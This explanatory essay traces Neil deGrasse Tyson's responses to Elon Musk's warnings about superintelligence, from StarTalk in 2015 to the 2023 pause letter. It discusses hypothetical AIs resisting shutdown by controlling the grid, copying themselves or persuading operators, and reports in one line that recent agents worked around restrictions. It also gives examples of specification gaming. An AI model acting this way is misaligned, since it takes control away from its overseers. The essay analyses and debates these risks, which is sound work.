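# Neil deGrasse Tyson's Responses to Elon Musk's Warnings about AI

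## What did Elon Musk warn of, and what did he ask governments to do?

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has warned since 2014 that advanced artificial intelligence could end human civilization, and he has asked governments to regulate it. He also co-founded OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT. Neil deGrasse Tyson, an American astrophysicist and broadcaster, interviewed Musk on the subject for his talk show *StarTalk* in 2015. Tyson is not an AI researcher, but he has spoken about the same fear many times since, sometimes in answer to Musk and more often to people who share Musk's view.

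Musk called AI an existential threat, meaning a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. He feared superintelligence, which would be better than the best humans at every mental task. It would go beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do the full range of mental tasks a person can do. He was not warning about narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as playing chess or finding a route, and which his own cars depend on.

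The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short because of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself smarter, then uses the gain to improve itself again. Designing AI is a mental task, so a system that matched people at all mental tasks could work on its own design, and each new version would be a better designer than the one before. *Our Last Innovation* (Preliasco, 2018), an article for the South by Southwest festival (SXSW) in Austin, Texas, describes the same loop. Nobody had built an AGI when Musk made the statements that follow.

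### The warnings, 2014 to 2018

On August 3, 2014, Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on Twitter. "We need to be super careful with AI," he wrote. "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second tweet that day, reproduced in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014), he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" and called that outcome "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer, hands over to the main system, and then has no further role.

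Musk's best-known warning came on October 24, 2014, at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department. An audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* has the full exchange. Musk answered that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was probably AI, and that he was "increasingly inclined" to want "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". In the line that made the headlines, he said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He compared AI developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon he summons. When someone asked about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Musk said it would be "like a puppy dog" compared with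 the real thing.

Musk was sometimes less pessimistic. At Stanford in October 2015, the year he also put his case to Tyson, he recalled that as a student he had chosen the five fields most likely to shape humanity's future. In the transcript that accompanies Stanford eCorner's *Elon Musk’s Vision for the Future* (2015), he says he thought the internet, sustainable energy and life on other planets would almost certainly do good, while genetics and AI were "a little more dodgy" and double-edged swords. Leaf (2017), in *Elon Musk Fears A.I. He Isn’t the Only Genius to Worry*, quotes Musk telling the journalists Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg in 2016 that "not all AI futures are benign", and also quotes his fear of despotic rule by a computer "or the people controlling the computer".

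Musk made his longest public appeal to officials on July 15, 2017, before more than thirty US state governors in Providence, Rhode Island. He told them that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology*. He said AI could hurt society as a whole, whereas car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food had hurt some people within it. He thought the public would not react until it saw robots killing people in the street.

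In February 2018 Musk quarreled with Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist. Pinker had said on a podcast that if Musk took the AI threat seriously, he would stop building self-driving cars, and that Musk plainly did not expect his cars to leave the road and mow people down. Musk replied on Twitter on February 27 that humanity was "in deep trouble" if even Pinker could not tell narrow AI from general AI, which has "a million times more compute power and an open-ended utility function". A utility function is the quantity that an AI system tries to make as large as possible. Musk did not define "open-ended", but the contrast with a car is fairly clear, since a car's task ends when it reaches its destination. Morris (2018) took Musk's side in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat*. Musk was right about the distinction, because the safety of a self-driving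 car is poor evidence about a machine with general intelligence. But nobody could have measured his figure of a million, because no AGI existed.

At SXSW on March 11, 2018, Musk dropped the "potentially" from his 2014 tweet and said, "Mark my words: AI is far more dangerous than nukes," in a session that Engadget covered in *Witnessing the Church of Elon Musk* (2018). Syrmopoulos, in *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’*, quotes him as saying that narrow AI would eliminate jobs and improve weapons but was "not a species-level risk", whereas superintelligence was. In a documentary released that April, he said that a "godlike" superintelligence could give its developer power over everyone else, and he called such a ruler "an immortal dictator from which we can never escape", as Fortune (2018) reported.

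On September 7, 2018, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he worried less about AI than before because he had become more fatalistic. He said AI was not necessarily bad, but that it was "definitely going to be outside of human control".

### Three claims that need separate defenses

Musk's warning usually combined three claims: that superintelligence can be built, that it would probably be beyond human control, and that governments should act before harm occurs. A listener can accept any one of these and doubt the others.

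Musk based his case that superintelligence was possible on the pace of progress. He reminded the governors that AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten the world's best Go players when many people had thought such a win was twenty years off or impossible. He also mentioned robots that learned to walk within hours. Preliasco adds AlphaGo Zero, which played only against itself and passed human level in about 70 hours. Axios, in *Elon Musk*, quotes him as calling it "obvious" that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a wide margin. However, all his examples were narrow AI. They showed how fast a machine could master one task, and he extrapolated from them to every task at once. When Rogan asked whether the point of no return was years or decades away, Musk gave no figure.

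Musk's demon comparison at MIT is famous, but it does little to support his warning about losing control of AI, because it assumes that control will fail. He gave the governors something closer to an argument. Suppose, he said, that an AI has the task of maximizing the value of a stock portfolio. One way to do so is to buy defense shares, bet against consumer shares and start a war. The AI could hack an airline's routing server, send a passenger jet over a war zone, and tip off the soldiers below that an enemy aircraft was overhead. Musk was alluding to the Malaysia Airlines jet shot down over Ukraine in 2014, though he stressed that he did not believe an AI was responsible.

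That example answers an objection that Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, raised the same week. NPR's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) quotes LeCun as saying that the desire to dominate "is not correlated with intelligence" and that people who predict robot takeovers are projecting human drives onto machines. LeCun may well be right, but the portfolio AI starts a war to raise the number it was built to raise, not to dominate anybody. The example is weaker on another point, because Musk never explained why the owners of such a system would give it so crude a goal and so much freedom, or why they would fail to notice and stop it. In the same talk, answering a question about hackers, he promised that Tesla's cars would have a button "that no amount of software can override", but he did not tell the governors why a more capable system would escape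 an off switch like that.

He also used "control" for two different dangers. In the portfolio example, an AI escapes its owners' control, while the documentary's immortal dictator is a person whose AI obeys. Musk told Rogan that on the way to "serious AI" the most likely danger was people using it against one another. Better engineering might keep a machine obedient, but it would not stop a tyrant who owned it. Musk also did not think losing control would necessarily be a disaster. "It could be terrible and it could be great," he told Rogan, according to The Singju Post's transcript, then added that "we will not control it".

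Musk wanted governments to act early because he thought the usual process of regulation was too slow for AI. He told the governors that regulation normally follows a disaster and a public outcry, with an agency appearing years later over the opposition of the companies concerned. With Rogan he used the example of seat belts, which the car industry resisted for more than a decade despite clear data in their favor. He argued that society survived that delay but might not survive a similar one with AI, so governments had to be "proactive in regulation, instead of reactive". John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, came away with another reason to act early, telling NPR that regulating an industry once it exists means "taking away something from somebody who's already got it".

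This part of the case does not require certainty about the other two, because a government may reasonably prepare for a possible disaster if it would be irreversible. But it does depend on how fast AI would become dangerous. If recursive self-improvement took decades, with visible accidents along the way, the slow process that led to seat belts might be good enough.

### What kind of regulation?

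Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, said he was surprised that Musk wanted rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". He said people would want to ban a gas that is colorless, odorless and explosive, and then there would be no natural gas. He asked what rules Musk had in mind beyond slowing down.

Musk said government should first set up an ordinary regulatory agency whose initial goal would be to "gain insight into the status of AI activity". The agency should then make rules for public safety. He modeled this on the regulation he already worked under, by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for rockets and by the transport and environmental agencies for cars. He said nobody would want to abolish the FAA and trust manufacturers not to cut corners in a bad quarter.

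Musk's second argument for an agency, probably the strongest he made in Providence, was that companies were racing to build AI because competitors would "crush" any that held back. Shareholders would also punish any firm that slowed down alone. Only a regulator, he argued, could tell "all the teams in the game" to pause until it was convinced that continuing was safe. This reasoning holds even if every company is well run and sincerely worried. Musk was already using the word "pause" six years before he signed an open letter that asked for one.

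It is less clear how the pause fitted with the insight. On Tesla's earnings call in August 2017, Musk complained of "straw man" accounts of his position and said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI. He said that insight "is different from oversight", and that government should at least have insight and could then decide which rules were appropriate. Korosec (2017) printed these remarks in full in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*. At SXSW he asked for a public body with "insight and then oversight to confirm that everyone is developing AI safely". Yet he told Rogan that he had tried for years to get people to slow AI down. The most natural way to reconcile these statements is that the agency would first collect information and later get the power to hold back a dangerous project, though Musk did not spell this out.

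Musk also did not tell the governors what test an AI would have to pass, or how capable a system must be before the agency would look at it. Earlier in the talk, he had given some support to Ducey's worry about premature rules by saying that regulations are "immortal" unless somebody kills them. His example was an old rule, from when cars frightened people, that required someone to walk ahead of every automobile with a lantern.

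The largest gap in Musk's proposals was international. At MIT he had spoken of national and international oversight, and he later joined a letter to the United Nations. In Providence he dealt with foreign competition only by predicting that American companies would not move to China to escape an agency, just as Boeing had not. He did not address competition from Chinese companies, which no American agency could order to pause. By Musk's account of the race, a country that held back alone would be in the same position as a company that did.

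Musk did not get the agency he wanted. According to TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018), he said he had taken his warning to the American government and to President Obama in person. "This was futile," he told Rogan. "I tried for years." His remaining plan was Neuralink, his brain-implant company, which was meant to give people a fast enough connection to AI to live in symbiosis with it.

### Musk's own stake in AI

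Musk funded AI research throughout these years. Before the tweet about nuclear weapons, he had invested in Vicarious, a San Francisco start-up that, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* noted, was trying to reach human-level intelligence in vision, language and motor control. When he spoke of demons at MIT, Tesla had just unveiled a car with "autopilot". Nerdist's *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence is Akin to Summoning a Demon* called the coincidence strange. OpenAI launched in 2015 with millions of dollars from him.

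Clancy (2017), in *Why Elon Musk Worries About Artificial Intelligence*, suspected Musk of protesting too much, and Domonoske (2017) reported that critics thought his speeches served his brand. A financial interest does not make a warning false, and Musk had a fair reply about self-driving cars, since they are narrow AI, which he had never called an existential threat.

The same reply does not apply to Vicarious or OpenAI, which were trying to build general AI. OpenAI's justification, which Clancy quotes, was that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory able to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". That is a coherent bet, but it also added a competitor to the race that Musk, two years later, asked the governors to slow down.

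## What did Tyson say when Musk made his case on StarTalk in 2015?

Two years before addressing the governors, Musk explained his fear of superintelligence to Tyson. Tyson did not dispute any of it in the parts of the interview that aired. The doubts came afterwards, in a studio discussion without Musk.

Tyson interviewed Musk at SpaceX's headquarters in Hawthorne, California, then commented on clips in the studio with his co-host, the comedian Chuck Nice, and Bill Nye, a science broadcaster and former Boeing engineer. The StarTalk episode, *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, came out on March 22, 2015, and was mostly about rockets, Mars and cars. Tyson left AI, Musk's greatest fear, for the last segment. In *Sunday*, the show's own preview, Simons (2015) told listeners that those fears "aren't shared back in the studio".

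Musk therefore never answered the objections. Listeners later voted the episode their favorite of the season, and StarTalk's *Season 6 Time Capsule (Part 1)* replayed his warning without the objections. The broadcast also omits some of what Tyson said to him. While discussing flying cars, Tyson mentioned a point from the interview that the clip left out, and a re-release, StarTalk's *Extended Classic*, directed subscribers to a longer version. Tyson may have pressed Musk harder than the clips show.

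### Musk's argument

Musk began with the comparison to nuclear weapons from his 2014 tweet, then made a more specific argument than his talk of a demon at MIT. If somebody created a digital superintelligence capable of "rapid recursive self improvement in a non-logarithmic way", he said, it could reprogram itself 24 hours a day on millions of computers, and "that's all she wrote."

Musk's case depends heavily on the term "non-logarithmic", which neither man explained on air. A quantity that grows logarithmically keeps rising, but more and more slowly, because each doubling of effort adds the same amount. If an AI's intelligence grew like that, it would need twice the computing power for one step up, four times for two steps and eight times for three, and people would probably have time to see what was happening. Musk assumed, without offering evidence, that the gains would not slow like this.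 He may be right, since a better designer finds improvements faster, but improvements can also get harder to find once somebody has made the easy ones.

Musk said of humanity's future that "we will be like a pet Labrador if we're lucky." Some reports, including sciencetech-blog's *Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like 'labradors'* (2015), have "we won't", but StarTalk's transcript has "we will", and only that fits the exchange that followed. According to sciencetech-blog, which labels the speakers in that exchange, Tyson took the idea further each time he spoke. He said that we would be the machines' pets and that they would domesticate us. Musk agreed, "or something strange is going to happen". Tyson added that the machines would keep and breed the docile humans and get rid of the violent ones.

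Headlines credited the pet comparison to Musk, but Tyson added its harshest part. Musk had offered the Labrador as the lucky outcome, and Tyson added that dogs are friendly because people chose which ones to breed. He was an interviewer building on his guest's joke, so his remark should not be taken as agreement. Still, the joke assumes that the machines are in charge and people cannot stop them, which those in the studio went on to doubt.

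### The machine that maximizes happiness

Musk then said that such a machine's utility function, which scores outcomes and so defines what the machine tries to do, was "of stupendous importance". The AI ranks outcomes by that score alone, so anything the function leaves out has no effect on the ranking, however much people care about it.

Musk gave the example of a machine told to maximize human happiness. He said it might conclude that "all unhappy humans should be terminated", or it might capture everybody and inject dopamine and serotonin, two chemicals involved in pleasure and mood, directly into their brains.

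If three people have happiness scores of 9, 8 and 1, their average is 6. A machine that maximizes the average can kill the third person and raise it to 8.5. Maximizing total happiness instead removes that incentive, because the killing would lower the total from 18 to 17. But if the third person is miserable enough to score minus 1, the killing would raise the total from 16 to 17. A programmer could change the function again, but it might still have other flaws.

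Giving people the drugs is a different kind of mistake. The machine has replaced happiness with the levels of two chemicals, which it can measure and control, and has raised those levels as high as possible.

A superintelligence would probably understand that nobody meant this by happiness, but understanding what its makers meant would not make that its goal. It would still act on its utility function. Musk's argument needed this point, but he did not make it on air.

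The happiness machine is a better example than the stock portfolio Musk later described to the governors, because the people who built the machine meant well. Like the portfolio example, though, it doesn't explain why anybody would build such a machine. Musk's conclusion was mild. "I'm just saying we should exercise caution," he told Tyson, and in the broadcast he didn't ask for an agency or a pause.

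### Nye and the coal shovel

StarTalk's transcript has no speaker labels, and press reports identify only some of the voices in the studio. Someone in the studio began by saying that Musk was "not talking about artificial intelligence" but about superintelligence, "the kind that can self-learn". Musk had drawn that distinction, but self-learning is a poor test of superintelligence, because AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go two years later and was still narrow AI.

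The people in the studio also sorted AI into narrow, general and super. They gave a calculator as an example of narrow AI and Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as an example of general AI, but Watson was narrow AI too. The mistake makes Musk's fear look sillier than it was, because it implies that general AI already existed and had done no harm.

Motherboard reported two arguments by Nye. He said a fifth of the world's people had no electricity and had never made a phone call, so he doubted that anyone in East Africa would much care if a superintelligence took over Chicago. He also said computers had become so reliable that people forgot that somebody, "literally or in a sense", was shoveling the coal.

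The argument about East Africa is a good answer to the fear that the world's computers might fail, because people who had never relied on them could carry on and humanity would survive. It doesn't address Musk's happiness machine, which would not spare unhappy people for living off the grid, since they lower the average as much as other unhappy people do.

The mention of coal led Nye to the off-switch argument, that a dangerous AI is a solvable problem because people can unplug it. He asked what happens if you unplug the thing. Someone suggested that it would find another source of energy, or have its own nuclear reactor. The next objection, the best of the program, was that Nye was relying on "the assumption that it would let you unplug it". Motherboard credits this to Tyson, as an account of what people like Musk worry about. Nye asked how the machine would create whatever stopped you,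 and said it seemed "like a solvable problem".

A little later someone told Nye that he "kinda" agreed, and that "at some point, you just unplug the dude". The speaker addressed Nye by name, so it was Tyson or Nice. If it was Tyson, he gave up a good objection quickly.

Tyson had argued the point with more conviction six weeks earlier, on an episode of StarTalk's *Cosmic Queries* that was mostly about rocket accidents. Another preview by Simons (2015) dates the episode to February 8. Tyson was answering a listener who had asked whether quantum computers could lead to a robot uprising. Raw Story's article about the exchange is easy to mistake for an account of the Musk episode because it opens with the fears of Musk and Stephen Hawking.

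When Nye brought up coal, Tyson said that the machines would control the grid and would not wait for anyone to plug them in. Nye asked who would shovel the coal, and Tyson answered, "They will!" He added that there was nothing strange about robots needing energy, since people have to eat three times a day.

Yet Tyson was no more alarmed than Nye. The uprising didn't sound "impending" to him, and he joked that a great change that is always about to happen was "the perfect setup for a cult". His doubt in February was about timing, so his calm didn't depend on the off switch, which he had just given a good reason not to rely on.

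### Would unplugging it work?

Nye was right that computers depended on people for their power, and that running a power station takes a lot of human work. People in the studio discussed *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a film in which the superpowers hand their nuclear arsenals to computers that run on their own reactors. Someone, probably Nye, objected that a reactor needs people to tend it. Nye brought up the same film when he repeated the off-switch argument for Big Think. But power station workers supply a whole region and cannot see which computers use the electricity, so they could unknowingly keep a dangerous machine running. The dependence would also end if machines learned to do the work themselves, as Tyson had suggested in February.

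People would also have to notice the danger in time, which nobody in the studio discussed. A machine that did obvious harm while it was still weak would be easy to stop. The hard case is a machine that gives no sign of trouble until it is too capable to stop. If Musk was right about machines improving themselves around the clock, the change from weak to too capable to stop could happen quickly. If he was wrong, and progress is slow and visible, Nye's position is much stronger.

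Nye also seems to have pictured one supercomputer with one plug, whereas Musk had spoken of millions of computers. Motherboard cited Stuxnet, a computer virus probably made by the US National Security Agency to attack Iran's uranium-enrichment plants. Stuxnet had no intelligence, yet it spread beyond its makers' control and infected Russian nuclear plants. The comparison is limited, because a virus is small enough to run almost anywhere, while an AI that needs a data center can run in fewer places.

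Even when people can unplug a computer, they may not want to. Motherboard pointed out that we might need the computer. An operator who had uncertain evidence of danger, but knew that unplugging the computer would shut down a bank or a hospital, would have good reason to wait.

The remaining assumption, that the machine would not interfere with its own shutdown, drew the objection in the studio. Nye wanted to know how it could interfere. Tyson had given one answer in February, that it could control the grid. It could also copy itself elsewhere or persuade the person at the switch not to use it. Musk's happiness example explains why it would interfere, although nobody in the studio made the connection. A machine that maximizes happiness would predict less happiness if it were switched off, so it would have a reason to prevent the shutdown. This doesn't require a fear of death, and the same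 reasoning applies to almost any goal the machine can pursue better while it is running. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents sometimes worked around restrictions to complete tasks. People could still shut those agents down, but their behavior makes it unsafe to assume that a more capable machine would leave its off switch alone.

Nye may still have been right that the problem is solvable. Engineers might be able to design a machine whose utility function gives it no reason to resist a shutdown. But they would have to do so before the machine was powerful enough to resist, which is roughly what Musk meant by caution. Nye and Musk could both be right that the problem has a solution and that nobody should build the machine without it. They mainly disagreed about how hard the solution would be to find, and neither gave much evidence on that.

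### The singularity, and what Tyson feared most

The studio then moved on to Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who predicts a "singularity", which the panel took to mean the moment when a computer is as smart as a human. Someone, almost certainly Tyson, since he talked of getting Kurzweil onto the show, said he was "just not with him on this" but did not want to bad-mouth a man who was not there. (Musk was not there either, though he at least had his recording.)

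Part of the panel's objection was that a computer is always plugged in and has no arms or legs, so it couldn't chase anyone down the street. Somebody answered that it would get other machines to do its bidding. The others offered the thermostat and the self-driving car as examples, and one of them said he was "cool with that", though he may not have considered the harm a self-driving car could do.

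Tyson would not accept that the world would be fundamentally different after the singularity. He said that machines had taken over physical labor, that "it happened slowly and we're fine", and that some people now had jobs repairing the machines. This is a reasonable guess about a slow change, but it is a weak answer to Musk, who feared a fast one. The machines that replaced physical labor also left people in charge of the thinking.

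The singularity, as defined in the studio, was also only the arrival of AGI, but Musk feared what might come next. A later StarTalk episode, *Gazing into the Future with Ray Kurzweil*, separated the two stages when it raised the question of whether computers would match people in less than 15 years and surpass them in less than 30.

To avoid leaving listeners "freaked out", the show closed with a clip in which Musk called himself "quite optimistic" and recommended settling another planet as life insurance against a catastrophe on Earth. The reply in the studio was that deflecting an asteroid would take less effort than making Mars habitable and shipping a billion people there. A listener who commented on SelfAwarePatterns' *Neil deGrasse Tyson interviews Elon Musk* credited that reply to Tyson. Like the off-switch argument, it treats a threat to humanity as a job for engineers. The blogger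 thought neither Tyson nor Nye was particularly worried about AI.

In the last minute the three men said what they feared most. Nice chose the dark, and Nye chose climate change, followed by asteroids. Tyson said he feared that "we lack the wisdom to understand our own fate" and so become its victims "rather than conquerors". Nobody mentioned AI, but Tyson's answer would fit Musk's happiness machine, whose builders get exactly what they asked for without having understood what they were asking.

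## Why did Tyson think such fears overblown between 2015 and 2025?

Tyson had given a good answer to the off-switch argument, so he must have had another reason for being calm. By April 2015 HuffPost had collected opinions on the dangers of AI from Musk, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and others, most of whom were worried. Tyson thought robots would have no reason to take over the world as long as people did not "program emotions into robots". HuffPost also quoted Musk's line about summoning the demon, but Tyson was speaking about the fear in general.

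*Should we fear AI?*, a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, presents Tyson's answer as the only one worth listening to and supplies reasoning for it. Evolution gave animals emotions, which drive them to look after themselves. A machine has only the drives its builders give it, and hardly anybody would want to buy one with an animal's selfishness.

A commenter called Disagreeable Me replied that any task is a goal, and that a machine can pursue a goal without feeling anything. Researchers had asked one program to design a circuit that produced a sine wave, a smooth, regular signal. It instead designed an antenna that picked up a sine wave from a nearby source. Another program was asked to design a jointed robot body to cover as much ground as possible in a set time, and one of its designs was a tower that fell over. The blogger answered that nobody would put such a program in charge of a power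 grid. That was true in 2015, but it depends on people staying cautious.

Another reader objected to the word "program" because he thought complex AI would come from selection and teaching. He was right about the method. Developers now train their models on data instead of writing out each behavior, so they do not choose every disposition a model develops.

Emotions came up again in February 2018, when Tyson chaired a public debate on AI in New York, transcribed in the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018). A child asked whether an AI that learned emotions might decide it didn't like humans anymore. Tyson said that machines which were superhuman in every way "might have super emotions". Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technology, said that machines could be very dangerous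 without emotions, and pointed out that nobody would want to be chased by a heat-seeking missile. He said that what mattered was "what goals we put into it".

The missile example shows that a machine can be dangerous without emotions. But people aim missiles on purpose, so it doesn't show how a machine could do harm that nobody intended. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had given an example of that earlier in the evening, in which a self-driving car hits a cyclist and explains afterwards that swerving would have woken the passenger. Tyson saw at once that he might have told the car not to wake him for any reason, and that its job was to obey. This is the same problem as Musk's happiness machine, on a smaller scale.

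### "We don't really understand consciousness"

Tyson told the 2018 panel that his "deepest skepticism" about AI developing as people imagine, especially in films, was that "we don't really understand consciousness right now in humans". He therefore could not see how anyone could "assert by fiat" that a smart enough computer would become conscious. As evidence, he said that bookshops have shelves upon shelves of books on consciousness because nobody has settled the subject, but only "like, two books" on gravity.

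Consciousness mattered to Tyson because he thought a conscious machine might come up with "values of its own", as he had put it to another panelist. Without consciousness, the machine would presumably keep the values people had given it.

Wellman said that he didn't understand consciousness either, but that it might be "beside the point", because people would have to deal with an AI that could do any job as well as any person, whether or not it was conscious. Tegmark agreed, saying that consciousness need not affect how a machine treats us, though it should perhaps affect how we treat the machine.

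Their reply is convincing. Tyson was right that nobody can simply declare that a computer will be conscious, but Musk's argument on *StarTalk* had never relied on the machine being conscious. A machine that maximizes happiness needs a goal and the ability to pursue it, and its makers can supply the goal.

Tegmark raised another weakness in Tyson's ignorance argument when the subject came up again. John Giannandrea, who led Google's AI teams, had said that scientists still had no idea how the human brain works. Tegmark thought engineers would probably build AGI before they understood the brain, just as they had built airplanes before mechanical birds. Tyson called that "a good point".

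### What Tyson asked the panel in 2018

Tyson also argued the other side for part of the evening. He said the panelists had been "shy" of a question he wanted to put to each of them. His argument was that the calculator on his hip calculated better than any human who ever lived, and that self-driving cars would one day outdrive everybody. He suggested it was therefore fair to ask, "for the safety of us all", whether a general AI would be superhuman too.

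Giannandrea objected that a growing collection of narrow tools does not add up to AGI. Tyson replied that he had not claimed it did. He was arguing only that if general AI ever arrives, it will probably pass human level, because computers have done so at one task after another.

Tegmark thought this very likely. He said the width of the birth canal limits the size of the human brain, and nothing similar would stop machines at our level, especially once they could design better machines. Giannandrea objected that one AGI should be compared with seven or eight billion people who talk and cooperate. Wellman answered that people communicate through slow, linear speech, while computers can exchange far more information. Helen Greiner, co-founder of the robot company iRobot, agreed that engineers would eventually match and improve on the brain, but said this would first require inventions whose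 timing nobody could predict.

Tyson's conditional argument supports Musk's first claim, that superintelligence is possible. Extrapolating from calculators is reasonable, though arithmetic is a clear task with right answers, unlike much of what people do.

The panel disagreed mainly about timing. Giannandrea put AGI "years, decades away" and said he didn't spend much time on it. Tegmark asked whether he would say that about climate change. According to Tegmark, the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected no AGI for at least 300 years, while most AI researchers in recent surveys expected it in perhaps 30 or 40. The disagreement is also relevant to Tyson, who had said in 2015 that the robot uprising didn't sound "impending". A danger that is decades off can still need decades of preparation. Giannandrea's evidence for a long wait was that Google's Go program could not play tic-tac-toe unless somebody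 programmed it to. That evidence is much weaker now that a single language model can handle many different tasks.

Quartz criticized Tyson for taking the fear of killer robots too seriously. He had opened the evening with a video of one four-legged robot holding a door for another, and had enjoyed the online comment "We're all going to die!" Quartz complained that this drew attention away from AI already in use, such as programs that help judges predict whether somebody will commit another crime. It said fears planted by "the likes of Elon Musk" distracted from the ethical questions that mattered.

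Quartz was partly unfair to Tyson. It reported that he had used the plot of the film *I, Robot* to ask whether real robots would get angry at people who kicked them. The museum's transcript shows that he asked about anger much earlier and brought up the film later, while explaining his doubts about consciousness. He also asked about biased facial recognition, fake news and unemployment. But Quartz had good grounds to criticize his answer to an audience member who asked about biases that nobody knows they have. Tyson told her that science has tools for finding bias and that she should sleep well, but it is much easier to find an error in a measurement than to agree on what counts as a fair prison sentence.

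### Driverless trams and old cockpits

Near the end of the debate, someone asked how the panel would reassure frightened people. Tyson answered that people get used to machines. Everyone has ridden the driverless tram between airport terminals, he said, and "no one freaks out". He also said that modern airliners barely need one person in the cockpit, and that he had been surprised to see four, one with a map and a compass, when he recently watched the 1970s disaster film *Airport*.

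Greiner had evidence for this from her own company, iRobot. When iRobot first described a robot vacuum cleaner to a focus group, the women imagined the Terminator pushing a vacuum and didn't want one in the house. They changed their minds when they saw the small disc that became the Roomba.

Tyson made the argument more forcefully in 2023, after students had begun using ChatGPT to write their essays. In Hunger for Wholeness' *Star-struck and AI Futures with Neil deGrasse Tyson (Part 1)*, he told the theologian Ilia Delio that computers had already won at chess, Go and *Jeopardy!*, guided cruise missiles and found the quickest way to grandma's house. He said few people had called that AI or been scared of it. People in "the world of the liberal artists" were panicking now that computers had reached it, but Tyson saw "no extra reason to freak out now".

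Tyson's answer is fair to someone who discovered AI in 2023, but it doesn't address the concerns of Musk, who had been warning about AI since 2014 and had never objected to navigation apps. Everything on Tyson's list was narrow AI. An airport tram runs on a fixed track and does one task, so we can learn little from its safety record about a machine that can choose its own methods.

Getting used to something is also poor evidence that it is safe, since people got used to leaded gasoline. In 2015, Disagreeable Me worried that familiarity would lead people to let AI do more and more. If that happened, the familiarity Tyson found reassuring would weaken the caution that the SelfAwarePatterns blogger was counting on.

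### Will there be other work?

On *StarTalk* in 2015, people in the studio took comfort in the fact that people now had jobs repairing machines. At the 2018 debate, Tyson raised the worry about job losses. He quoted a statistic that 70 percent of men drive some kind of vehicle for a living. The figure is far too high, and he allowed that it might be exaggerated, but he said that self-driving vehicles would put all those men out of work and that he wasn't sure anybody was thinking about them. Giannandrea answered reassuringly that technology had displaced workers throughout history and "people find other jobs to do", that the change would take many decades, and that somebody would still have to build and maintain the vehicles.

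By 2023 Tyson sounded more like Giannandrea. He told Delio that machines had first replaced human bodies, which freed people to do other things, and that robots now built better cars than human assembly lines had. He said computers were replacing brain power in the same way. "I don't have a problem with that," he said. "I'll use my brain for other things."

That is more a hope about how people will spend their time than a prediction that they will be paid for it. Tegmark had raised a harder problem at the debate. He argued that anyone who says there will always be jobs left for humans is predicting that AI researchers will fail to build AGI. He was cheerful about jobs disappearing, provided that everyone shared the wealth, and pictured people with far more time to live as they wanted. Tyson found it "so hopeful" that he expected them to create things and "not just consume video from the couch".

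None of this answers Musk's main fear. A society could find work for everybody and still lose control of its machines.

### The pause letter

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to "immediately pause for at least six months" the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. More than 1,000 people signed, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose the pause if the laboratories would not.

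Tyson answered the letter directly in May, on a Fox News podcast. Fox News' *Astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson warns AI could be 'nail in the coffin'* quotes him as calling a pause "completely unrealistic". He said countries all around the world cared about AI, and the United Arab Emirates even had a minister for it, so a letter "signed by a bunch of people" would not stop anything. The article mentions Musk as a supporter of the pause, but Tyson's quoted words are about the letter and its signers as a group.

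Tyson was right that the laboratories would not pause, but that did not mean a pause was unnecessary. Musk had not expected companies to hold back voluntarily either, so he had asked the governors for a regulator. Tyson thought the signers should have called on everyone to "re-double our efforts" to identify the harm AI might cause and prevent it, but the letter did ask for that. He and the signers mainly disagreed about whether this work could be done while training continued.

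According to Fox News Radio, Tyson thought that some concerns were real but many were overblown, that the culture would adjust, and that AI needed some rules. The "immediate threat" he saw was fakery, including cloned voices, which criminals were reportedly using to demand ransoms. But he saw a bright side even to fakery, because the fakes might become so good that nobody would trust the internet for anything and people would "simply shut it down".

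### Captains of industry

A few weeks later, at the technology conference Rev 4, someone asked Tyson whether he was optimistic or pessimistic about AI. InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* reports that he dismissed the idea of AI overlords and attributed much of the alarm to fear of the unknown. He also questioned the people raising it, saying that "heads of AI, captains of industry" were telling everyone to be afraid, "and we presume they understand what they're talking about."

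Tyson named nobody in the remarks that InformationWeek printed, though Musk was certainly a captain of industry. Tyson's complaint is sound as a warning against borrowed authority, since success in selling cars does not make someone an expert on machine minds. It is much weaker against "heads of AI", who run the laboratories, and Fox News Radio noted that many AI researchers were voicing the same fears. Tyson had never worked in the field, so he could hardly claim better credentials than they had.

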